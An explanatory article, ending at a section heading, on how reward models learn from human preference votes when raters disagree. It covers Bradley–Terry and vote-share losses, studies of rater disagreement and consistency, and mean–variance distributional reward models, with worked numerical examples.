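# Distributional reward models and the down-weighting of items on which raters disagree

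## How does a reward model learn from raters, and what happens when they disagree?

A reward model scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it on human raters' judgements of AI-written responses, then use its scores to train another language model or to choose among that model's outputs. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most give each response a single number, but raters often disagree, and a single number can record little of that disagreement. One attempt to represent it is the distributional reward model, which predicts a spread of rewards for each response. Another proposal is to down-weight the items on which raters disagreed, which means multiplying their contribution to training by a factor below one, or to filter them out.

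*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

### From a vote to a score

Each item of preference data is a prompt with two candidate responses, which one or more raters compare and vote on. In a typical item from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response works through a list of factors in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it is a matter of personal preference.

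Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Lambert notes that the most common practice is to discard that information and keep only a winner and a loser. Raters can also rank several responses at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, ranked four to nine responses per prompt.

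The reward model is usually a language model itself. Developers remove the part that predicts the next word and put in its place a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into one number, the reward. To connect rewards to votes they need a rule for how likely a rater is to prefer one response to another, and the standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of the two responses. Then

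P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its input here is the reward gap, Δ = r(A) − r(B). A gap of zero gives a probability of one half that the rater prefers A, and a large positive gap gives a probability close to one. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the gap unchanged, so a reward of 2.3 has no meaning on its own. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) state the underlying assumption that each response has a fixed reward plus random noise, and the rater picks the response with the higher total. The noise has the same spread for every response, however divisive the response may be.

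Training adjusts the reward model so that the votes it has seen become probable. For a single vote in favour of A the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −ln σ(Δ).

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. The book presents the model's simple loss as an advantage and does not claim that the model captures every source of variation in preferences.

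The policy is the language model whose responses the reward model scores. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, for drifting too far from the model they started with. In best-of-N selection, the policy stays the same and writes N responses, and the user gets the one with the highest reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the items, without a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss to an implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and a frozen reference model's probability for it. The arithmetic of votes and reward gaps is therefore the same for DPO, with the implicit reward in place of a learned one.

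### Three votes against one

Suppose four raters judge the necklace item. Three prefer the long response, A, and one prefers the short response, B.

A developer can record these votes in two ways. A majority label keeps only the winner, A, while a vote share, or soft label, keeps the fraction of raters who preferred A, 0.75. Zhang and colleagues describe the majority vote as standard practice. They also test treating each rater's vote as a separate training example. For this item, that is equivalent to using the vote share, because three copies of the loss for A plus one copy of the loss for B equal four times the vote-share loss.

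With a vote share s, the loss is

loss = −[s ln σ(Δ) + (1 − s) ln σ(−Δ)].

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap Δ is σ(Δ) − s, where σ(Δ) is the predicted probability that a rater prefers A and s is the share of raters who do. With s = 0.75, the slope is zero when the predicted probability is also 0.75. The odds on A are then three to one, so the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the gap grows to 3, the model predicts that 95% of raters prefer A. The loss then rises from 0.56 to 0.80, and training reduces the gap back toward 1.10.

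Under the majority label, the slope is σ(Δ) − 1, which is negative at every finite gap. Widening the gap from 1.10 to 3 now lowers the loss from 0.29 to 0.05, and widening it further lowers the loss again. Because the label omits the dissenting vote, the item is indistinguishable from one on which all four raters chose A.

| Votes (A–B) | Vote share | Gap that minimises the vote-share loss | Majority label |
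|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 1.00 | none (the loss falls as the gap grows) | A |
| 3–1 | 0.75 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | A |
| 2–2 | 0.50 | 0 | none without a tie-breaking rule |

In practice, gaps stay finite because a reward model scores all its items with one set of parameters, so votes on similar items constrain each other, and because developers commonly stop after a single pass through the data. But majority labels still exaggerate the gaps. In a large family of items like the necklace one, 75% of people might prefer the longer answer on each item. If three randomly chosen raters vote on each, the longer answer wins the majority on about 84% of the items, and a reward model fitted to those labels learns a gap of about 1.69 instead of the correct 1.10. With five raters per item, the figures rise to 90% and 2.16, so collecting more votes but keeping only the majority label makes the learned preference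 more lopsided.

A well-calibrated gap also doesn't guarantee a balanced policy. Lambert derives the policy that best trades reward against the drift penalty. Relative to the starting model, it multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward gap and β is the weight on the penalty. For a gap of ln 3 (about 1.10) and β = 1, the multiplier is 3. For β = 0.1 it is 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049, and a policy that started out indifferent would almost never write the response that one rater in four preferred. Best-of-N selection, if offered only A and B, returns A every time, whether the gap is 1.10 or 10.

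### Why the fourth rater might have dissented

There are at least three explanations for a split, and a reward model ought to learn something different from each.

The two responses may be nearly equal in quality, so that each vote is close to a coin toss. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first applications of RLHF to language models, warned that its comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, especially when the outputs were similar. Its authors agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when comparing four responses at a time. If a 3–1 vote arose this way, the correct gap between the two rewards is near zero, and A won the majority by chance.

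Alternatively, the fourth rater may have chosen B by accident. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) excluded items with fewer than four raters because a lone dissenter among three may simply have clicked the wrong button. The dissenter in a 3–1 vote is also alone, so requiring four raters mainly adds confidence about 2–2 votes. If the dissent was an accident, all four raters preferred A, so the majority label is the better record and the gap should be large.

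Raters may also disagree because they want different things. One may clearly prefer a buyer's guide, and another a quick answer. A gap of 1.10 is then accurate as a population average but doesn't describe any individual rater. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreements they studied come from individual taste or underspecified prompts, and they take this as evidence against treating disagreement as noise.

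*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It classes disagreement from inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes as noise, which better procedures can reduce. It classes disagreement from raters' own beliefs and experience as signal, which researchers should capture and analyse. Near-ties fit neither class well, since the raters have made no mistake and hold no strong view.

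It is impossible to tell from the vote count alone which explanation is right. If every vote is a coin toss, four raters split 3–1, in either direction, half the time. If all four prefer A but each votes for B by mistake 5% of the time, about 17% of items get a 3–1 result for A. If three-quarters of the population prefers A, four raters drawn at random vote 3–1 for A about 42% of the time. Because four votes are a small sample, nearly a third of items in that last population would come back 4–0 and look uncontested.

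### Disagreement among raters is not uncertainty in the model

A reward model's score can be uncertain because the model was trained on too little relevant data or because raters disagree. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric, meaning that it comes from variation in the data itself. Training on more items reduces the epistemic uncertainty but doesn't remove the disagreement among raters.

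A popular way to measure uncertainty is to train several reward models and compare their scores. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten under identical conditions and compared them on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. The median variance of the score for the better response ranged from 3.81 on ordinary chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts. Some of this variance is harmless, because adding a constant to all of a model's rewards doesn't change its preferences. But the ten models also differed in the gap between the two responses' rewards, and sometimes in which response they ranked higher. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), which also uses ten reward models, attributes such differences to limited data and randomness in training.

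All ten models learned from the same labels, so the spread among them mainly measures epistemic uncertainty. Given plenty of items like the necklace one, with vote shares as targets, all ten would settle near a gap of 1.10, and their spread would be almost zero even though the raters disagree. On an unusual prompt, the models' scores may vary widely when any group of people would be unanimous. In practice, model spread and rater disagreement are likely to overlap somewhat, since contested items may also be harder to fit. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) build a set of reward models that split the way the raters do, but they have to train for that goal explicitly.

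The method is a rough measure even of epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tested it on synthetic data with a known amount of rater noise and found that the spread among models moderately predicted a model's errors. Larger sets of models gave better predictions. On real human data, using the spread to choose which items to label next brought no significant improvement.

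*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures model uncertainty from the spread across a set of networks, and separately measures rater variation from several human annotations of the same case. Many datasets do not have several annotations per case.

### When there is only one vote

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project, most comparisons went to a single labeler. Only about 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool used for calibration. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for datasets with several identifiable raters per item and found few. PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item. Jha could not use HelpSteer2, another widely used dataset, because it came with scores already aggregated across raters,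 though Zhang and colleagues had by then released individual annotations for it. According to Lambert, many popular datasets for DPO now contain no human votes because a strong language model rates the responses instead.

A reward model can still learn from disagreement when each item has only one vote. Suppose a hundred items like the necklace one are each judged by one rater, and 75 of those raters choose the longer answer. Minimising the loss moves the model's predicted win probabilities towards the win rates in the data, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, so the model can still arrive at a reward gap of about 1.10. In this case, single votes preserve the disagreement better than majority labels would. But nobody can tell from single votes which items would have split the raters. A developer who wants to down-weight those items therefore has no vote counts to use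 and must first predict the disagreement.

Even when the votes are available, a reward model that gives each response a single number can represent a split among raters only by narrowing the reward gap, as Fang and colleagues observe. A narrow gap can therefore mean either that the responses are equally good or that the raters disagree. Developers have to decide how a reward model should represent disagreement and, separately, whether disagreement should reduce an item's influence on training. They can train a distributional reward model on every vote at full weight, or down-weight contested items while keeping the plain Bradley–Terry model.

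## Why do raters disagree, and how often?

Both decisions depend on how often raters disagree and why. The most detailed evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who studied two existing datasets with several raters per item. They obtained the individual votes, which the datasets' creators had published only in aggregate, and released them as MultiPref-Disagreements and HelpSteer2-Disagreements. Most of the prompts come from real users.

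### How many items split the raters

In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 items. They chose the better response or called a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. The dataset's 189 raters, recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, judged about 225 items each.

HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 items, each rated by three to five people from a pool of roughly 1,000 US-based workers. Raters scored the helpfulness of each item's two responses separately, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues took the difference between a rater's two scores as that rater's preference, counting a difference of 1 as slight and 2 or more as significant.

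"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" defines an item as a diverging preference if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one rater's preference was significant. A 3–1 split with one significant vote therefore counts, but a 2–2 split of only slight preferences doesn't. By this criterion, 39% of MultiPref items and 24% of HelpSteer2 items diverge.

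The rates depend on how disagreement is defined. If an item counts only when each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it, the rates fall to 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2, which reverses the order of the two datasets. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, use a looser definition. They count every MultiPref item on which raters preferred different responses, however slightly, and get 45.6%.

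The disagreement rate also depends on the number of raters. If 80% of people prefer A, three raters split 48% of the time and four raters 59% of the time. Scoring the responses separately also creates ties whenever a rater gives both the same score. So the gap between 39% and 24% doesn't show that MultiPref's items are more divisive.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

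κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same overall mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Correcting for chance agreement can change the result drastically. In the validation of *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on how language models use remembered preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but because they accepted nearly everything, the agreement expected by chance is also 99.5%, so kappa is exactly 0.

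Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. Zhang and colleagues use the quadratic weighted version, which charges each disagreement the square of its distance on the answer scale:

κ_w = 1 − (observed mean squared distance) / (mean squared distance expected by chance).

Weighted kappa here measures disagreement by the squared distance between two raters' answers on a five-step scale from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better". A one-step difference counts as 1, and answers at opposite ends count as 16. The weighted kappa is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which means the average squared distance is 73% of the chance level in MultiPref and 61% in HelpSteer2. This is weak agreement, but kappa does not show why raters disagree.

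### Ten causes

To find out why raters disagree, Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging items from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of the authors then labelled 50 new items from each dataset.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
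| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply vs. refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse vs. refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because one item can have several causes. A long, heavily formatted answer may lose one vote because of its length and another because of its headings.

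The two answers to the necklace question differ in verbosity, the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Raters also disagree when a prompt is underspecified, such as "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response introduces itself as a database server and lists its strengths, while the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Raters in MultiPref also disagree about refusals, for instance over whether to list acceptable ways of physically disciplining a pet, but such disagreements are rare in HelpSteer2.

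The "errors" are mistakes in the responses. One rater may catch a false statement that another misses, or both may notice it and weigh it differently. The list does not include raters' own mistakes.

The percentages are rough. With 50 items, the 95% confidence interval for the 44% figure for verbosity runs from about 30% to 58%, and sampling chance could easily explain the gap between 14% and 24% for errors. The three authors also had to judge what had influenced other people's ratings. Their kappa, which counts only identical sets of causes as agreement, is 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that here gives partial credit for overlapping sets, is 0.68 and 0.62. The authors agreed much more about the causes than the raters had about the responses, but they still differed often.

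Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between raters is not noise. They base this on an analysis in which factors such as complexity, verbosity or underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of disagreements.

### Is most of the disagreement really not noise?

The taxonomy shows that most diverging items contain a difference about which reasonable people could disagree. It does not show whether that difference caused the split, because it covers only diverging items. Two responses to the same prompt usually differ in length and layout, and presumably they often do even when all the raters agree. If 38% of the unanimous items also had a conspicuous difference in length, verbosity would not help explain which items split. Labelling a sample of unanimous items in the same way would test this.

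The method also could not detect careless votes, because causes were inferred from the prompt and the responses, and a misclick leaves no trace in either. If a rater skimmed both answers to the necklace question and pressed the wrong button, one response would still be long and the other short, and "verbosity" would still be a sensible label.

"Noise" can mean either error or random variation. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) treats an annotator's uncertainty as a source of plausible variation, not error. By that standard, a rater who can't decide and picks a response at random has made no error, but the vote is still random variation because the same rater might well choose the other response tomorrow. Zhang and colleagues make a good case that much disagreement is not error. However, their data cannot show that it would recur if the same raters voted again, because every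 vote on an item came from a different person.

### Do the ratings form separate groups?

If raters hold firm and opposing tastes, their ratings should bunch at separate points on the scale. Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern in the same two datasets. In HelpSteer2, the helpfulness ratings that different people gave to a single response formed separate clusters in 28.2% of cases. In MultiPref, the overall judgements comparing two responses formed separate clusters in 37.2% of cases. They conclude that disagreement is often clustered or polarised and is more than small fluctuation around an average.

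With so few ratings, though, gaps appear easily. In a population with one broadly shared opinion, for example, half of the people might give the middle rating on a five-point scale, 20% each of the neighbouring ratings and 5% each extreme. The ratings of three people drawn at random would span at least two points 42% of the time, close to the 43.5% that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer2. About 24% of the time, at least one rating between the highest and the lowest would go unused. If such a gap counts as separation, most of the 28.2% could arise without opposing camps. In MultiPref, the gap may just be the tie option, which nobody happened to choose.

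Wang and colleagues answer the worry about artefacts by pointing to harmlessness, on which MultiPref's raters were fully consistent for 87.1% of items. This shows that the answer format alone doesn't make raters disagree. But many prompts raise no question of harm, and raters will agree on those simply because both responses are harmless, much as the two annotators who accepted nearly everything agreed. High agreement on harmlessness is therefore weak evidence about whether the splits on helpfulness are stable.

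### Asking the same rater twice

Asking raters to vote again on the same item can show whether they disagree because their preferences differ or because each rater's choice varies. Two populations could both choose the long response on the necklace item three-quarters of the time. In the first, three-quarters of the people always choose it and the rest always choose the short one. In the second, everyone leans weakly toward the long response and chooses it three times in four.

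| Population | Four raters vote 3–1 for the long response | Two different raters agree | One rater, asked twice, agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, differing tastes | 42% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Shared, wavering preference | 42% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Only the last column distinguishes them. More generally, let p be the probability that a given rater chooses A, assume that repeated votes are independent, and ignore ties. Then the rate at which raters agree with themselves minus the rate at which they agree with each other is twice the variance of p across raters. If raters agree with themselves no more often than with each other, the data contain no sign of stable differences in taste.

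Response lengths don't differ between the two populations, and neither does the cause an investigator would assign to the votes afterwards. A rater in the second population might sincerely say they chose the short answer because it was brief, then choose the long one the next week because it was thorough. An investigator who identifies the feature that decided one vote therefore still doesn't know whether it would decide the next.

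People can also give reasons for choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 participants choose between AI responses and then justify their choices. On 200 trials, the justification page secretly showed the rejected response as the selected one. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and their justifications on those trials were as long as genuine ones and took as much time to write. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page showed the other response, which was factually wrong, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

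The page did not show the two responses side by side, so some of this is ordinary forgetting. Some justifications also drew on the response the participant had originally chosen, and Wu did not measure whether people would repeat their votes. The experiment still makes stated reasons weak evidence of a settled preference. The causes in the taxonomy are even weaker evidence, because outside observers assigned them.

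Few studies have asked raters to repeat their preference votes. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Consistency is Key* that language researchers should measure agreement within annotators, which few datasets report, as well as agreement between them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like responses that draw on their personal information, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called a response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the difference between those two rates could be chance, though it is in the expected direction.

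A repeat rate of 68% is low enough that raters' inconsistency alone could produce frequent disagreement. Suppose that all raters have the same preference on each item and choose the preferred response 80% of the time. Each rater would then repeat a vote 68% of the time, and four raters would split on 59% of items. MultiPref's raters favoured opposite responses on only 45.6% of items.

The comparison is loose. Some participants who failed to repeat a preference may have moved to "about the same" rather than to the other response, and MultiPref's raters could also call ties. The tasks also differ, since the participants judged answers to their own questions and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, which should if anything have made the choices easier to repeat. Still, instability of roughly this size would be enough to produce splits as common as MultiPref's.

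### Sway and inconsistency

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give more evidence of instability in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that researchers should check whether raters' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and form opinions on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

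Their tests use the scores that PRISM's participants gave to responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. PluriHarms includes three pairs of prompts that have the same meaning in different words. There were 281 cases in which an annotator rated both prompts in a pair. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical wording.

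The PRISM examples are striking but less informative, because they were selected for inconsistency and so cannot show how common it is. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 44 cases in which scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. In one, a person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classify 25 of the 44 cases as answers with no underlying preference and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot.

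Inconsistency in individual annotators' ratings does not always average out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not screen for it with a questionnaire about those traits.

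It is unclear how far this undermines Zhang and colleagues, because the two groups studied different kinds of judgement. PRISM and PluriHarms record scores on a 100-point scale. A person can change a score by 20 points and still rank two responses in the same order, and rating a prompt's harmfulness is a different task from comparing two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than rating an abstract quality, and that many such judgements probably rest on stable preferences.

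Other studies do find stable differences between individuals. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and later saw some pairs again in reversed order. They were highly consistent with themselves but agreed only weakly with each other about overall similarity (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373), as would be expected if each applied a fixed standard of their own. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their pairwise kappas were only 0.31 to 0.41, and they favored different answers; for example, one chose "neutral" most often and another "contradiction". Independent errors at a common rate would not produce such different habits. Neither study concerns preferences between responses, so they show that raters can differ in stable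 ways, but not how much of the disagreement in MultiPref or HelpSteer2 such differences explain.

Even a perfectly repeatable vote may not reflect a difference in values. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. If each applied that reading consistently, their disagreement would count as stable on a repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues would rewrite the instructions in this case. They would exclude or down-weight answers that reflect no preference, and keep genuine disagreements as training signal. Their rule for reducing weight therefore depends on whether a person gives the same answer when asked again, which a 3–1 vote from four different people can't show. They leave open whether weighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

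## How does a reward model predict a mean and a variance?

Reward models are usually trained on votes without the information that would explain them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this missing information "hidden context" and propose mean–variance reward models for language models to detect its effects.

Hidden context is anything that influences a vote but isn't part of the reward model's input. It includes a rater's identity when developers pool votes anonymously, the way a rater reads the instructions, and the day of the week if it affects the choice. It also includes random error, such as a rater's inconsistent judgement of quality. A model that measures the effect of hidden context therefore doesn't show whether raters hold firm, opposing tastes or share one weak preference.

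Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families, and a paragraph about the grant makes an answer one point less useful to each of them but ten points more useful to each low-income user. The paragraph then adds 1.2 points of usefulness for the average user, but 80% of users would vote against it.

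### Standard training ranks responses by how often they win

With hidden context, a reward model has to combine many people's values into one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training does this by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the alternatives.

This follows from the slope of the loss, which for each pair is the predicted win probability minus the actual share of votes. At the minimum, these differences add up to zero for every response, so a response's predicted win probability, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted average, so the rewards rank the responses by how often they win.

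The order can differ from the order by average value, as in this example from the proofs. Raters compare each pair of responses equally often, and each rater picks the response they value more.

| Response | Value to raters | Average value | Wins against the other two | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 1.03 |
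| B | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% | 1.17 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% | 0 |

A has by far the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. B still gets the highest reward because it beats C so reliably. Under the fitted rewards, A would beat B 46% of the time, but the true rate is 60%.

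The theorem assumes unlimited votes, spread equally across all pairs, and a separate reward for every response. Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, and with two responses the Borda winner is the majority winner. Comparisons from other prompts affect a response's score only because the reward model scores similar responses with the same parameters, so how closely a trained reward model follows the Borda count has to be tested experimentally.

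The Borda count is not always a bad rule, either. It gives extreme values less weight than an average does, which hurts the low-income students in the admissions example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Raters, like voters under a Borda count, may also have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

They also identify a case in which the problem disappears. If raters' deviations from the average value are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, then under mild conditions Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by average value. The ranking can be wrong when some responses are more divisive than others, as A is in the example, which is a good reason to estimate the spread of each response separately.

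A model that estimates the spread may still be unable to recover the average. Suppose everyone values one response at 0. Half of the raters value a second response at 3 and the other half at −1, for an average of 1. In a different population, the two halves value it at 1 and −3, for an average of −1. The vote is 50–50 in both populations, so no method that uses only the winner of each comparison can determine which response is better on average.

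### A second output for the spread

A mean–variance reward model has two outputs where an ordinary reward model has one. Siththaranjan and colleagues added a two-output layer to Llama 2, Meta's open language model. The first output is the mean reward, μ. They pass the second through the softplus function, ln(1 + e^x), to get a positive standard deviation, σ, and the variance is σ².

The model treats the reward that a randomly chosen rater gives a response as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. The rater prefers A if the draw for A is higher than the draw for B. If the two draws are independent, then

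P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a vote in favour of A, the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. The formula goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published on paired comparisons in 1927. If σ is the same for every response, it behaves much like the Bradley–Terry model.

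If A's mean is 1 point higher than B's and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that 76% of raters prefer A. If A's standard deviation rises to 3 and nothing else changes, the figure falls to 62%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that σ is meant to capture the effect of hidden context and not epistemic uncertainty.

A model can learn a spread from votes that record only a winner because the spread affects how a response fares against different opponents, as one of their simulations illustrates. Each response is a number between 0 and 1, and everyone values responses below 0.8 at face value. For responses of 0.8 and above, a hidden coin toss determines whether the rater values the response at twice its number or at zero. A response at 0.9 therefore wins half of its comparisons with a response at 0.1, and also half of its comparisons with one at 0.7. A model with a single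 reward and fixed noise can't produce that pattern, but one that gives the response a large σ can come close. By Borda count, the response at 0.9 ranks level with one at 0.4. The mean–variance model in the simulation learned high variances for the responses above 0.8.

### Using ties and the strength of preference

The loss that Siththaranjan and colleagues use does not account for ties or distinguish slight preferences from significant ones. Zhang and colleagues' model, Mean-Var (KL), does both. It also outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response, but it predicts the probability of each of five labels, from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better".

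The model starts from the difference between the rewards that one rater gives to A and B. This difference has a normal distribution with

mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

The new quantity, ρ, is the correlation between the two rewards. Zhang and colleagues introduce it because raters tend to judge similar responses similarly. For example, a rater who dislikes long answers will mark down both responses if both are long. The two rewards then vary a lot from rater to rater, but the difference between them varies little.

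Zhang and colleagues calculate ρ from the votes instead of having the model learn it. They multiply the share of raters who called the item a tie by a constant η. They tried η values of 0, 0.5 and 1 and kept the one that worked best on separate development data. If two of four raters call a tie and η is 0.5, ρ is 0.25. With both standard deviations at 1, the variance of the difference then falls from 2 to 1.5. Ties also enter the loss twice, as votes to predict and through ρ, which changes the prediction. Because ρ depends on the votes, it is unavailable for a new item, and after training Zhang and colleagues use only the means and standard deviations.

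The model labels the pair a tie if the difference is between −0.5 and 0.5. It labels A slightly better if the difference is from 0.5 up to 1.5, and significantly better from 1.5 upwards. The same limits with a minus sign apply to B. In effect, the model rounds the difference to the nearest whole number. This matches how Zhang and colleagues turned HelpSteer2's scores into slight and significant preferences.

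Suppose the means are 1.0 for A and 0.2 for B, both standard deviations are 1, and ρ is 0. The difference has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The probability that a rater finds A significantly better is the probability that the difference is at least 1.5:

1 − Φ((1.5 − 0.8) / 1.41) = 1 − Φ(0.49) ≈ 31%.

The same calculation at the other cut-offs gives 27% for "A slightly better", 24% for a tie, 13% for "B slightly better" and 5% for "B significantly better".

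Training compares these probabilities with the votes. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

loss = Σ q ln(q / p).

Here q is the share of raters who gave a label, p is the predicted probability of that label, and the sum runs over the five labels. Suppose one of four raters finds A significantly better, two find it slightly better, and the last finds B slightly better. The loss counts all four votes, including the dissenting one, and comes to 0.42. It would be zero only if the predicted probabilities matched the vote shares exactly.

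To stabilize training, Zhang and colleagues replaced Φ with the logistic function and added 0.05 to each label's probability before rescaling the five probabilities to sum to one. Neither change is negligible, as the table shows for the worked item. The table assumes that the logistic function takes the same input as Φ.

| Label | Normal distribution | Logistic function | Logistic function, plus 0.05 and rescaled |
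|---|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 31.0% | 37.9% | 34.3% |
| A slightly better | 27.4% | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| Tie | 23.7% | 16.2% | 17.0% |
| B slightly better | 12.7% | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| B significantly better | 5.2% | 16.4% | 17.1% |

The logistic curve has heavier tails, so it triples the probability that a rater finds B significantly better. A standard logistic distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so σ in the trained model measures spread but is not itself a standard deviation. The added 0.05 gives every label a probability of at least 4%. This limits the loss from a single surprising vote and should make the model less sensitive to misclicks.

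### Telling a near-tie from a polarised item

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to vote shares gives a gap of zero both when the raters have no preference between responses A and B and when half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. A mean–variance model can use the five labels to distinguish these cases.

With equal means, no correlation and a normal distribution, the five labels have these probabilities:

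| Standard deviation of each response | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 12% | 76% | 12% | 0% |
| 1 | 14% | 22% | 28% | 22% | 14% |
| 3 | 36% | 9% | 9% | 9% | 36% |

Four ties move the model towards the first row, while two significant votes on each side move it towards the last. With the loss of Siththaranjan and colleagues, the votes on such an item carry no information about the spread if the means are equal, because the formula then predicts an even split whatever the standard deviations are.

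The distinction is only as reliable as the strength labels. Raters may mean different things by "significantly", and one who calls every preference significant will make items look more polarised than they are. If the data records only the winner of each comparison, a model has to infer the spread from other comparisons.

### Comparisons alone do not fix the variance

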